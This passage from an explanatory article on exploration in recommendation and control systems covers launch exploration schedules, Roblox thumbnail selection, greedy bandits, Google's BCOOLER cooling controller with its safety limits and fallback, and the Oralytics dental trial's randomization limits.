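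3. Calculate the expected regret of the schedule, Σ n_t·[ε_t·(regret of random choice) + (1 − ε_t)·(regret of the learned policy on day t)]. The second regret falls as the earlier rates rise.
4. Improve the schedule by *gradient descent*. The computer calculates how the regret would change if each day's rate rose slightly, moves all the rates a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.
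5. After each day, update the estimates of θ_a with the real data and recalculate the rates for the remaining days. Engineers call this *model-predictive control*.

A stripped-down version shows what the calculation does. Suppose all viewers have the same tastes, and let h be the number of random ratings that halves the initial variance for a title. After m ratings of each title, a share h/(m + h) of that variance remains, so the estimates themselves vary with the other m/(m + h). The expected gain from choosing the title with the highest estimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the estimates. The learned policy therefore earns a share

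√(m / (m + h))

of the gain over random choice that a system with perfect knowledge would earn. This share rises quickly at first and then flattens, so early ratings are worth much more than later ones.

The next table uses h = 20 and five titles. It compares the launch above, which spikes on day 2, to one whose audience builds more slowly: 2 percent on day 1, 18 percent on day 2 and 20 percent on each of the next four days.

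| Share of the possible gain | Spike | Increasing traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best fixed rate (about 14%) | 61% | 65% |
| Everyone on day 1, nobody later | 80% | 69% |
| Best schedule | 81% | 80% |
| Rate on day 2 in the best schedule | 6% | 40% |

Both launches have the same titles and total audience, but the best exploration rate on day 2 is about seven times as high in the second launch. In that launch, only 100 people arrive on day 1, and 4,000 are still to come after day 2. In the first launch, day 2 is the worst time to experiment because so many people are watching that day.

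### What the simulations found

Che and colleagues ran the full method on two collections of film ratings, MovieLens and the data from the Netflix Prize competition. They fitted a model to the ratings and treated its predictions as the viewers' true tastes. In each run, they picked 5, 10 or 15 films to treat as new and added random noise to every rating. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs for each combination of films, audience size and traffic pattern.

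They also tested *Thompson sampling*, which keeps a probability distribution for each title's appeal. It draws one value from each distribution and shows the title with the highest draw, so a title's chance of being shown is about the same as its estimated chance of being the best. The table gives results for the Netflix data with 5 titles and 5,000 viewers. Regret here is the average shortfall in rating per viewer.

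| | Steady traffic | Increasing | Spike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best constant ε0 | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Exploring only in the first batch | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Explore-then-commit, best budget tried | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Calculated schedule, fixed in advance | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| Calculated schedule, re-planned daily | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.053 | 0.061 | 0.097 |

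In the launch with a spike, exploring only in the first batch cut regret by more than half compared with the best constant rate, which the researchers chose in hindsight. Daily re-planning lowered regret by another 0.002, about one standard error. Exploring early, which requires no optimization, therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

Re-planning made a clearer difference with increasing traffic, where the first batch was too small to learn much from. With 15 titles, fewer than seven people saw each one on the first day. First-batch exploration had a regret of 0.232, worse than the best constant rate, which had a regret of 0.194.

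The method itself did poorly in the 15-title case. The schedule fixed in advance had a regret of 0.232, the same as first-batch exploration, and re-planning reduced it only to 0.157. Explore-then-commit reached 0.104 with a budget chosen in hindsight. The paper's claim that its methods match or beat the best simple rule is therefore too strong. The poor results may be partly due to the assumed distribution of θ_a, which the researchers deliberately left uncalibrated. If it exaggerates how much titles differ, the calculation will overestimate how informative a few ratings are.

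Errors in the traffic forecast mattered less. With very noisy forecasts, re-planning had a regret of 0.030 in the spike case and 0.031 with increasing traffic, about the same as before.

Thompson sampling did worst in the spike case. Che and colleagues attribute this to over-exploration, since the method doesn't account for how soon the launch will end. Their version also appears to make one set of draws per day and use it for everyone, so an unlucky draw on day 2 would affect all 1,750 viewers. Drawing separately for each viewer might have worked better.

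The simulated tastes follow the same linear formula that the planner uses, and they never change. The menu also contains only new titles, whereas a real service could show a viewer an older film that she is already expected to like. Exploring with everyone on day 1 would then give up some reward. In the simplified example, if the incumbent earned half of the possible gain, exploring on day 1 would lose 2.5 percentage points in the spike launch. That loss is still small for a policy that earns about 80 percent of the possible gain, but a company with a good incumbent and a large opening-day audience would need to do this calculation before exploring with everyone.

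### Keeping a minimum rate

If the system explores only on the first day, the log contains no evidence about alternatives on later days, which is the gap Microsoft warned Personalizer customers about. The optimization can prevent this by keeping every ε_t at or above a minimum. Che and colleagues tested a minimum of 5 percent with 10 titles. The figures below are again for 5,000 viewers in the Netflix data.

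| | Steady traffic | Increasing | Spike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First batch only | 0.062 | 0.145 | 0.078 |
| First batch, then 5% | 0.075 | 0.102 | 0.082 |
| Re-planned daily, no minimum | 0.061 | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| Re-planned daily, at least 5% | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The minimum exploration rate raised regret by about a fifth with steady traffic and by very little in the spike case. With increasing traffic it lowered regret, even for the re-planned schedule. An ideal planner could not benefit from a minimum, because it could already choose the higher rates. The improvement suggests that the planner stopped exploring too early, and that a minimum rate protects against errors in the planner's assumptions.

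The resulting log still has little random data on each title. With 10 titles and a rate of 5 percent, the probability floor is 0.005, so random draws show each title to only about 24 of the 4,750 viewers who arrive after day 1 of the spike launch. IPS can then weight a rating by as much as 200. The first day's log is much better, since each title has a propensity of 0.1. But people who watch on opening day may be keener than those who come later, so the first day's log alone could misrepresent the whole audience.

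### Setting the rate for a new thumbnail

Over-exploration has also been a problem in a live system. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gaming platform Roblox uses Thompson sampling to choose each game's thumbnail image. New data take three to seven hours to reach the model.

The usual starting assumption is that a new thumbnail's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If the current winner succeeds 9 percent of the time, a rate drawn at random for the new thumbnail will be higher about 91 percent of the time. The new thumbnail therefore gets most of the traffic until the first update, however bad it is.

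Zhao and colleagues simulated this with batches of 10,000 showings and a new thumbnail that succeeded only 1 percent of the time. By the calculation above, the new thumbnail would get about 9,100 showings in its first batch and lose about 730 successes. In the simulation, the standard method got 763 fewer successes than their corrected version, out of roughly 8,800.

The correction sets the starting assumption so that the new thumbnail has a chosen probability, such as 3 or 10 percent, of beating the current winner. A cruder rule, which gave the new thumbnail 3 percent of showings for one batch, came within 36 successes of the correction. Choosing a sensible rate mattered far more than the method of applying it.

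In a 20-day live test, Roblox compared rates of 3 and 10 percent with its existing system. The share of showings that led to a sufficiently long play session rose by about 0.2 percent at both rates. The share of showings that went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner fell from 64.1 percent to 52.1 percent at the lower rate and 50.6 percent at the higher one. But the existing system also erased all its data on the old thumbnails whenever a new one arrived, so part of the improvement must come from keeping that data.

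New thumbnails became winners about 72 percent of the time at either rate. Roblox launched the 10 percent version partly because it settled on a winner faster in complex cases, and partly because game developers could barely see a 3 percent share on their dashboards and thought the system was neglecting their new images.

### The case for almost no deliberate exploration

If early data is enough for a launch, a system with a steady flow of varied users might need hardly any random choice. The best-known evidence for this is *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018), which turned more than 500 classification datasets into bandit problems by treating the labels as actions and telling the learner only whether its guess was right.

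A greedy learner came a close second to the best method, which explores according to how uncertain its predictions are. Across the 330 datasets held out for testing, greedy had 54 more significant wins than significant losses against epsilon-greedy.

This ranking is less secure than it sounds, partly because it depends on coding the more common outcome as zero. The choice of coding was also where the mistake lay in MSN's first experiment. With the other coding, the best method's wins over greedy exceeded its losses by 64 datasets instead of 7. About three quarters of the classification datasets also have only two actions, so there is little to explore. On the 36 held-out datasets with at least ten actions, greedy's lead over epsilon-greedy was only 7 datasets.

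Bietti and colleagues also used each method's log to estimate the value of choosing at random. Epsilon-greedy's log gave good estimates, but the logs of the more efficient methods gave biased ones because those logs contained too few of the other actions. They conclude that uniform exploration usually lowers reward but may be crucial for evaluating other policies later.

Differences among users can make up for a lack of deliberate exploration. Suppose a service has a comedy and a thriller, and its model underestimates how much people who like both genres would enjoy the thriller. The service still shows the thriller to devoted thriller fans, who vary in how much they like comedies. Their ratings show how a taste for comedy affects enjoyment of the thriller, and the model can use them to correct its predictions for everyone else.

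Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, state exactly how much variety this takes. Take any direction u in the space of user features and keep only the users with x·u ≥ 0. The condition, which they call *covariate diversity*, is that these users must still vary in every direction. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[x·xᵀ·1{x·u ≥ 0}]

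must stay above some positive number for every u. With two actions, the model's current estimates split the users along one such direction, so each action always gets a group varied enough to correct the estimates. Under this condition and a linear reward model, greedy learning with two actions is as good as the best exploring methods, up to a constant factor. With more actions, their proof guarantees success only with some probability.

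The condition fails if one feature is the same for everyone, as when a model includes a general quality score for each title. An unlucky start can then make a title look worse for every viewer, so nobody sees it again. According to Slivkins and colleagues, greedy learning appears to need both varied users and a reward model with a fixed formula, such as a linear one. If the only assumption is that similar users respond similarly, greedy learning fails in almost every case.

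Operators may not know whether their users are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose *Greedy-First*, which starts without exploration, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and switches to an exploring method if they aren't.

More recently, Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues (2025) argue in *RIE-Greedy* that ordinary model training already adds some exploration. They study models that improve through a series of small corrections. To avoid fitting noise, engineers hold back a random part of the data and stop training when further corrections no longer improve predictions on that part. A different random split can produce a different model, which may rank a different action highest.

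With two actions, the model keeps the apparent difference between them only if the same action does better in both halves of the data. Otherwise it rates them equally and chooses at random. Suppose each action has 100 observations, with success rates of 60 and 50 percent. In about 15 percent of splits, a different action does better in each half, so the model chooses the action with the lower overall success rate about 8 percent of the time, close to the rate under Thompson sampling. As the data grows, such splits become rare and the model explores less.

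However, this exploration happens once per training run rather than once per decision. In the example, a system that retrains every night would show everyone the better-looking action on about 85 percent of days and choose at random on the rest. Within a day, the model's top-ranked action usually has a propensity of 1 and every other action 0, so the log is of little use for IPS even if the system performs well.

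Li and colleagues tested the idea in simulations built from an email campaign with 50 possible offers. When the simulation used only two facts about each customer, training with early stopping helped a great deal, but well-tuned softmax did better. Epsilon-greedy could lower the reward. With 113 facts about each customer, all the methods did about equally well. They advise starting with less than 5 percent, or even 2 percent, of decisions going to actions other than the top-ranked one.

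Their simulations started with 1,000 random decisions, and the version with stable tastes then ran for 10,000 more. The "greedy" system in that version was therefore a form of explore-then-commit, and about 9 percent of its decisions were random. They also raised the success rate from 0.3 percent in the real campaign to about 6 percent in the 113-feature version, which made learning much easier than in practice. The results support a low exploration rate after a random start, which is roughly what Che and colleagues found, but they don't show that a new system can do without exploration.

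### What a greedy system misses when conditions change

The datasets in the comparison by Bietti and colleagues never change, which they call a key limitation. Li and colleagues simulated a change in customers' tastes, spread over 15 rounds of training. The system trained only on recent data, and the random decisions from the start were no longer in that data when the change began. The models with early stopping still adapted faster than those without it, and extra exploration helped little or not at all. This is the best evidence here for going without exploration, but the change was mild, and the variety of customers kept most offers in use.

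A greedy system has much more trouble when an action it no longer uses becomes the best one. Its predictions for the actions it does use stay accurate, so its data show no sign of a problem. For this reason, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, treat forced exploration as essential. Their method has an ordinary learner try a small set of actions at regular intervals, and checks those results for a change in the average reward. When it detects a change, the system discards what it has learned and starts again.

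Trying those actions more often speeds up detection but loses more reward in the meantime. Suppose a site has 10,000 visitors a day and ten actions. The action it usually shows has a click rate of 5 percent, and a randomly chosen one averages 3 percent. If an unused action improves to 8 percent, detecting the change takes about 100 showings of that action.

At an exploration rate of ε, the site loses 200ε clicks a day to exploration. It shows the improved action 1,000ε times a day, so noticing the change takes 0.1/ε days. It loses 300 clicks on each of those days, or 30/ε clicks per change. If such changes happen f times a day on average, the total loss per day is

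200ε + 30f/ε,

which is lowest at ε = √(0.15f). One change every two months would justify a rate of 5 percent, and one a year would justify about 2 percent. At a rate of zero, the site would lose 300 clicks a day indefinitely.

These rates are close to those Li and colleagues recommend, but the reason for them is different. Such a change may never happen during a week-long launch, so the operator can let the rate fall almost to zero after the first day or two. A system that runs for years should keep a small rate permanently, even when recent results show no benefit. Restarting the learner after a change also erases what it has learned, so where bad decisions have serious consequences, the operator needs another policy to take over until the learner has caught up.

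## Google's building cooling: exploration with a return to the existing controller

A bad decision in cooling a large building can do lasting harm, and a competent controller is usually already in place. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a learning system that controlled cooling at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The team came from Google, its AI lab DeepMind, and Trane, which supplies building controls.

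BCOOLER ran the chiller plant, which cools the water that absorbs heat from a building's air. The existing policy was a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations (SOO). It switched equipment on and off and set targets, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller. Simpler controllers inside the equipment then adjusted it to meet those targets. BCOOLER took over the SOO's job but left the simpler controllers unchanged. Every five minutes, it read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings to minimize energy use.

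The default policy π0 was the learned policy. The SOO was outside the mixture, as a reserve that could take the plant back.

### One decision, step by step

BCOOLER first lists the combinations of settings it could choose. With only four values for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million. It applies 59 limits as it builds the list, leaving about 100,000 candidates. It also samples small changes more densely than large ones. For example, if a temperature target could move by 0.5 to 8°F, half of the sampled changes would be 2°F or less.

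Ten neural networks, each trained from a different random start, then predict what every candidate would do over the next 15 minutes. They predict the plant's average power use and the readings of sensors that have to stay within 24 further limits. For a sensor with an upper limit u, BCOOLER removes a candidate if

μ_c + α·σ_c > u,

where μ_c is the networks' average prediction, σ_c is the standard deviation across the ten predictions, and α is 1. The more the networks disagree, the further a candidate has to stay from the limit.

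BCOOLER then chooses among the remaining candidates. With probability 1 − ε it acts cautiously and takes the candidate with the highest value of −μ_E − α·σ_E, where μ_E and σ_E are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted power use. With probability ε = 0.05 it explores and draws a candidate at random, with probability

P(a) = exp(β·score(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·score(b)), where score(a) = −μ_E + α·σ_E and β = 0.01.

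Uncertainty about power use therefore makes a candidate less likely to be chosen in a cautious decision and more likely to be chosen in an exploratory one. Luo and colleagues call this an "optimistic modification" of epsilon-greedy. They also call β a temperature, but it multiplies the scores, so it is equivalent to the softmax parameter λ.

The table works through three invented candidates, with an upper limit of 45°F on the water temperature.

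| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted power use, in kW | 500 ± 10 | 505 ± 40 | 480 ± 15 |
| Predicted peak water temperature, in °F | 44.2 ± 0.3 | 44.0 ± 0.6 | 44.8 ± 0.5 |
| Peak temperature plus margin | 44.5 | 44.6 | 45.3 |
| Cautious score | −510 | −545 | removed |
| Exploratory score | −490 | −465 | removed |
| Probability when exploring | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Overall probability | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0 |

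Uniform exploration at the same rate would select each candidate, including C, with probability at least ε/3, or 0.017. BCOOLER never selects C because the water might get too warm under C, even though C has the lowest predicted power use.

The exploratory draw may be close to uniform among the candidates that pass the filter. If the scores are in kilowatts, a candidate that looks 100 kW better is only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. If they are in the standardized units that the networks train on, the scores barely affect the choice. The softmax therefore adds little to the protection that the limits and the preference for small changes provide.

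With tens of thousands of candidates left, exploration chooses each one with an overall probability of about one in a million. Another policy would almost never match the logged choice exactly, so inverse propensity scoring is useless. BCOOLER instead learns through a model that can generalize from one setting to similar ones, so it depends on that model being right.

### Why a random choice does more harm in a building

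A decision in a chiller plant can constrain later decisions, whereas a random story on a news page affects one visitor once. The plant could not switch chillers on and off more than once every two hours. Suppose an operator explored on 5 percent of decisions by picking the number of running chillers uniformly at random from zero to three, and every change had to stand for two hours, or 24 decisions. A random change would leave the plant with the wrong number for 24 decisions. The policy would then switch back for at least 24 more, and the next random change would come about 26 decisions after that. The plant would spend about a third of its time with a randomly chosen number of chillers.

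BCOOLER didn't explore the number of chillers, which the engineers set by written rules, or the order in which the chillers take turns, which can change only every few weeks. The learned policy chose the other settings, whose effects appear within 5 to 15 minutes.

BCOOLER's networks predict average power because an hour of low use can offset an hour of high use. For the sensor limits, they predict the highest or lowest reading, because good readings at other times don't undo a violation. If the water stays at 43°F for three hours and then spends an hour at 51°F, it averages 45°F, but the clinic has still had an hour of poor cooling.

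*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents in learning systems, discusses this under the name *safe exploration*. It points out that epsilon-greedy makes "no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations" and names industrial control as one area where that could cause serious trouble. It also describes several remedies. Designers can hard-code limits, which works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They can also let the learner explore freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, or allow only actions from which a trusted policy could recover.

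BCOOLER combines hard-coded limits with a trusted controller, the SOO, but it doesn't check whether the SOO could recover from each candidate action. The limits were also difficult to write down, because facility managers could easily recognize a bad situation but had never had to list every one in advance, let alone as inequalities. One resulting limit was a formula with six quantities nested inside minimums and maximums.

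### When the filter's model ignores the settings

The filter depends on the accuracy of the networks' predictions. The team started with less than a year of data from the SOO, which is fully deterministic and had kept many settings the same throughout. As a result, the early networks often learned to predict from the state of the plant alone, without using the settings, and still had low prediction errors on the SOO's data.

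A network like this predicts the same water temperature for all 100,000 candidates, so the filter either keeps them all or removes them all. Using ten networks doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, because their predictions will be similar and the safety margin will be small.

The team found the fault by testing the networks against engineering knowledge. For example, running two chillers instead of one wastes energy when the building needs 200 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW) but saves energy at 800 tons. The engineers turned a few dozen such relationships into tests and used the combined result as the main criterion for deploying a new model. They also cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, sometimes accepting larger prediction errors to get a model that responded correctly to the settings.

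Even then, the model hadn't learned how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. One solution was to train only on data from the days when BCOOLER was in control, even though there was about ten times as much data from the SOO. Logs from a deterministic controller such as the SOO limit what a model can learn, as with Personalizer's Apprentice mode, and here the limit was severe enough that the team excluded them from training.

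This doesn't show how much the 5 percent of exploratory decisions contributed. BCOOLER made only about 14 of them in a full day of control. Its ordinary decisions also varied much more than the SOO's, and the team retrained the model every day.

Some risk would remain even if the networks were accurate. If the prediction errors were normally distributed with standard deviation σ_c, a candidate at the edge of the filter would break its limit about 16 percent of the time. A policy that minimizes energy will often end up near that edge. In some situations, for example, BCOOLER tried to make the supply water as warm as the 45°F limit allowed.

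### Handing the plant back

The existing controller, the SOO, ran each plant until a Trane operator switched control to BCOOLER. Control returned to the SOO automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action. Trane or the BCOOLER team could also switch BCOOLER off by hand at any time, but only Trane could switch it back on.

Some handovers happened because BCOOLER's limits contradicted one another and left it with no candidate actions, not because the plant was in danger. The team had to work out with Trane which limits to relax. They also found the SOO taking actions that BCOOLER's limits prohibited, so returning control to the SOO put a familiar controller in charge but didn't guarantee that the plant would stay within those limits.

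Switching back to the SOO carries risks because the SOO starts with the plant in the state BCOOLER left it. If exceeding a limit triggered the automatic switch, the water may already be too warm, and the SOO needs time to cool it. If a chiller has just shut down and the two-hour rule also applies to the SOO, that chiller may not be available. A large jump in the settings could disturb the plant further.

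*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes eight safety mechanisms in BCOOLER's predecessor in Google's data centers, including a gradual transfer during failovers "to prevent sudden changes to the system". Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the local control system checked every instruction against its own limits before carrying it out.

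The SOO was a more dependable fallback than the editors' ordering at MSN because it needed no daily human work. The SOO also ran the plant every other day during BCOOLER's live tests, so the operators would probably have noticed if it had stopped working properly.

### What the live tests found

The test at each site lasted three months, in a season between warm and cool weather. BCOOLER and the SOO alternated daily. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. They discarded the first two hours after every handover so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results.

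BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, assigns the 9 percent to the university and the 13 percent to the mixed-use building, based on the order in which the original paper introduces the sites.

As at MSN, these gains already account for losses from exploration. They exclude any loss from a handover, which fell within the discarded hours. This matters little for a system that stays in control for months, but an operator can't learn from these tests how much would be lost in an emergency return to the SOO.

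The savings are probably smaller than they would be at a typical plant, because engineers had tuned the SOO before the tests. One gain came from running the cooling towers harder to produce colder condenser water, which saved more power at the chillers than it added at the towers. The SOO had kept that temperature target fixed, so no one could have learned this from its log.

Both controllers sometimes broke the sensor limits. At one site, BCOOLER stayed within them most of the time, about as often as the SOO did. Some violations occurred because the limits were too tight for either controller. Luo and colleagues say that occupants were as comfortable as before, but they infer this from the sensor limits rather than from occupants' reports.

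BCOOLER's savings grew during the test. More data may have improved the model, but the team also fixed software, and the autumn weather left more room for savings. The team didn't have time to test versions with and without each feature, so it's unclear how much of the growth came from exploration.

Gamble and Gao report larger savings in the data centers, rising from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. They compared energy use with historical performance, which gives weaker evidence than alternating two controllers in the same season. They also kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

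### How newer systems avoid experimenting on occupants

More recent projects tend to delay live exploration or avoid it. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the valves that admit chilled water to a hotel's cooling units. The researchers had "no licence to explore", so they first trained the controller in a simulator built from the hotel's records. The simulator often reproduced correlations in the records instead of the effects of moving a valve. For example, rooms with open valves tended to be hot because the old controller opened the valves when rooms got hot.

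The second version of the controller learns each night from recorded data. In an early replay test, its valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the incumbent's. The researchers therefore added a penalty for moving away from the policy already deployed. This penalty works much like the KL penalty in anchored softmax. Because the deployed policy is itself learned, the penalty prevents sudden changes without tying the controller to the hotel's original rules.

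Rules that the learner cannot change also limit each valve to moving at most 10 percentage points from its last actual position every five minutes, whichever controller set that position. This prevents a sudden jump when the learner takes over. But fully opening a closed valve would take 50 minutes, so an operator would want the fallback to be exempt from this limit in an emergency.

Since September 2026, the first version has run on 104 units in *shadow mode*, in which the system records the controller's decisions but doesn't carry them out. There are no live results yet for energy or comfort. Ali and colleagues conclude that their replay tests can show whether a policy is fit to take control, but that finding out whether it is better requires an active trial.

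*LC-Opt* (2025) sets out a similar plan for liquid cooling in data centers, moving from simulation with guardrails to a small physical test rig, then shadow mode, and finally supervised control of noncritical equipment. This is safer than starting with random actions in a working building, but shadow mode has the same limitation as Apprentice mode.

In *The Smart Buildings Control Suite*, Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues (2024) write that this caution has a drawback, because being unable to explore "severely limits" how far a learner can improve on the policy that produced its data. They offer simulators as a partial answer. In *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026) describe a competition, now under way, in which entrants train controllers on simulated buildings. Live trials at four sites will follow, but the entrants will never control the equipment directly.

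Learning from logs can still work in some plants. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a production data center where a system trained this way saved 14 to 21 percent of energy. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

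*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a different trigger for the fallback in power networks. A conventional optimizer takes over whenever the learner is too uncertain about its chosen action. The designers set the uncertainty threshold so that the fallback covers a chosen share, such as 95 percent, of past situations where the learner's mistakes were critical. BCOOLER uses uncertainty to remove individual candidate actions, and returns control to the SOO only when none remain, a limit has already been broken, or a person intervenes. The newer trigger can act earlier, but it would miss a fault like the one in BCOOLER's early networks if the model were confidently wrong.

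In a survey, Rawat finds that production systems usually give the learner a narrow part of the job and keep the existing controller around it. Rawat advises firms to spend most of their effort on logging, guardrails, monitoring and retraining. In one example of restricted exploration, a 2015 pilot at five hotels in Shanghai, an epsilon-greedy pricing system explored 10 percent of the time, but a random discount could be at most one step away from the current best one. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8 percent. A hotel can withdraw a bad discount the next day, but Rawat advises against live exploration where a single mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible and no guardrail would catch it.

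## Oralytics: limits on randomization in a dental health trial

Oralytics is a phone app that uses a learning algorithm to decide when to send people prompts about brushing their teeth. A badly chosen prompt does less harm than a badly run cooling plant, but the recipients were dental patients in a clinical trial, so the researchers had to look after them and also produce data other scientists could trust.

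*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang et al., 2024) describes the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 70 days each. Every participant got an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing. Twice a day, the algorithm chose whether to send a prompt, for a total of 140 decisions per person.

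The system used the learned policy by default. The clinics had no existing policy for sending prompts, so the team had to invent a fallback. It had to settle the details in advance because the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register their design beforehand, and because improvised repairs would have made it hard for others to know what the participants had received.

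### From a belief to a probability

The trial measured brushing in seconds, subtracting any time the participant pressed too hard and capping the total at 180. The algorithm's reward was this number minus a penalty for prompting someone who had recently received many prompts. The penalty started when a person had received prompts at about 80 percent of recent decisions, or 50 percent if they already brushed well. It represented the risk that people would start ignoring the app.

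Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the model behind the decisions. In simplified form it is

reward = f·α + a·(f·β) + noise,

where a is 1 if the app sends a prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The list f describes the situation with five numbers: the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts, whether the participant opened the app the day before, and a constant. The first term predicts the reward without a prompt, and f·β predicts how many seconds a prompt would add.

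The model is Bayesian, so it keeps a probability distribution over possible values of α and β and narrows it as data come in. All participants shared one model, which the system updated every Sunday. The starting distribution came from a pilot with nine people. In it, the expected gain from a prompt was 53 seconds, with a standard deviation of more than 50, for someone who had opened the app the day before, and zero for everyone else.

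Thompson sampling, which Netflix and Roblox used to choose among titles and images, would send a prompt with a probability equal to the chance that it helps. Oralytics uses a smoother version. If x is the gain in seconds, the curve is

ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 5·exp(−0.515·x)),

and the probability of sending is the average of ρ(x) over the model's beliefs about x. (The paper's text has 3 in place of the 5, but only 5 produces the value of 0.3 that it reports for x = 0.) The table compares the two methods when the model's estimate has a standard deviation of 10 seconds.

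| Estimated gain from a prompt | Probability under ordinary Thompson sampling | Probability under Oralytics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 10 seconds | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| −10 seconds | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| −30 seconds | 0.001 | 0.20 |

The smoothing matters most when a prompt has no effect. In that case, the sending probability under ordinary Thompson sampling does not converge, because the estimated effect can end up slightly above or below zero by chance. One run of the trial might finish with a sending probability of 0.9 and another run with the same design might finish with 0.1. Under the smooth curve, both would approach 0.3 as the data accumulated, so a repeat of the trial would treat people similarly.

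### What limits of 0.2 and 0.8 cost, and what they buy

Oralytics keeps the probability of sending a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, however certain the model is. Sending and not sending a prompt each have a probability of at least 0.2, so the limits act as a probability floor, as in epsilon-greedy. With two actions, epsilon-greedy gives each a probability of at least ε0/2, so a floor of 0.2 corresponds to an exploration rate of 40 percent, which is even higher than MSN's. Oralytics has the same probabilities as epsilon-greedy at that rate when the model is certain which action is better, and probabilities closer to 50 percent when it is uncertain.

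Suppose a prompt always adds 10 seconds to a participant's brushing, and the model estimates this effect correctly. Without limits, she would get a prompt at all 140 decisions. With the probability of a prompt limited to 0.8, she gets about 112 and loses 280 seconds of brushing over ten weeks, or 2 seconds per decision. That is roughly 3 percent of the trial average, which was about 69 seconds per decision, counting the many times when people didn't brush. A participant for whom prompts are useless still gets about 28 of them, or nearly three a week.

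In return, the researchers can estimate the effect of a prompt from the data. If the app sends prompts with probability p over N decisions, and the rewards have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the estimated effect is roughly

σ / √(N·p·(1 − p)).

The pilot data give a σ of about 62 seconds. In the next table, we assume that each of the 72 participants with usable data is at the upper limit for all 140 decisions.

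| Upper limit on the probability of sending | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful prompts missed, out of 140 | 28 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Brushing lost per decision, if a prompt adds 10 seconds | 2 s | 1 s | 0.1 s |
| Standard error of the estimated effect | 1.6 s | 2.1 s | 6.2 s |
| Data needed, compared with a coin toss | 1.6 times | 2.8 times | 25 times |

With a limit of 0.99, the trial would probably miss an average effect of 5 seconds, because that is less than one standard error. With a limit of 0.8, the same effect would be about three standard errors. The case for 0.8 over 0.9 is weaker, since 5 seconds would still be more than two standard errors at 0.9. But the researchers also wanted to know *when* prompts help. In a situation that covers only a tenth of the decisions, the standard error is about 5 seconds at 0.8 and 6.5 at 0.9, so the extra randomness is more useful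 there.

The Oralytics team doesn't seem to have compared different limits on the randomization probabilities. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), a paper from the planning stage, used limits of 0.1 and 0.9 in its simulations and left the final choice to the scientific team. Later simulations tested several features of the algorithm, but every simulation used 0.2 and 0.8. MiWaves, a related trial on reducing cannabis use, adopted the same limits, according to *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024).

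The standard errors above are also a little too small because they treat the decisions as independent. In Oralytics, one person's brushing this week changes the shared model, which changes the prompts that everyone gets next week. *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2022) shows that ordinary formulas can understate the uncertainty in such cases and derives a correction. Researchers generally take the problem seriously. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026) reviews 36 studies of adaptive experiments and finds only one that used a conventional analysis with no adjustment.

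### What happened when the software failed

Phones could receive new decisions only when the participant opened the app, and many people don't open a toothbrushing app every day. The system therefore prepared a schedule for the next 70 days every morning, and each step had its own fallback:

1. The system collected the latest brushing and app data. If some of it was missing or malformed, the system stored the record but didn't learn from it.
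2. It built a new schedule for each participant. If any part of this failed, it chose each action in the schedule by a coin toss, with a probability of 0.5.
3. The phone downloaded the schedule. If it couldn't, it kept following the last one it had.

A schedule relied less on the participant's data as it aged. It used their current data on the first day and their last known brushing record for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, it made each decision at random with a probability of 0.5.

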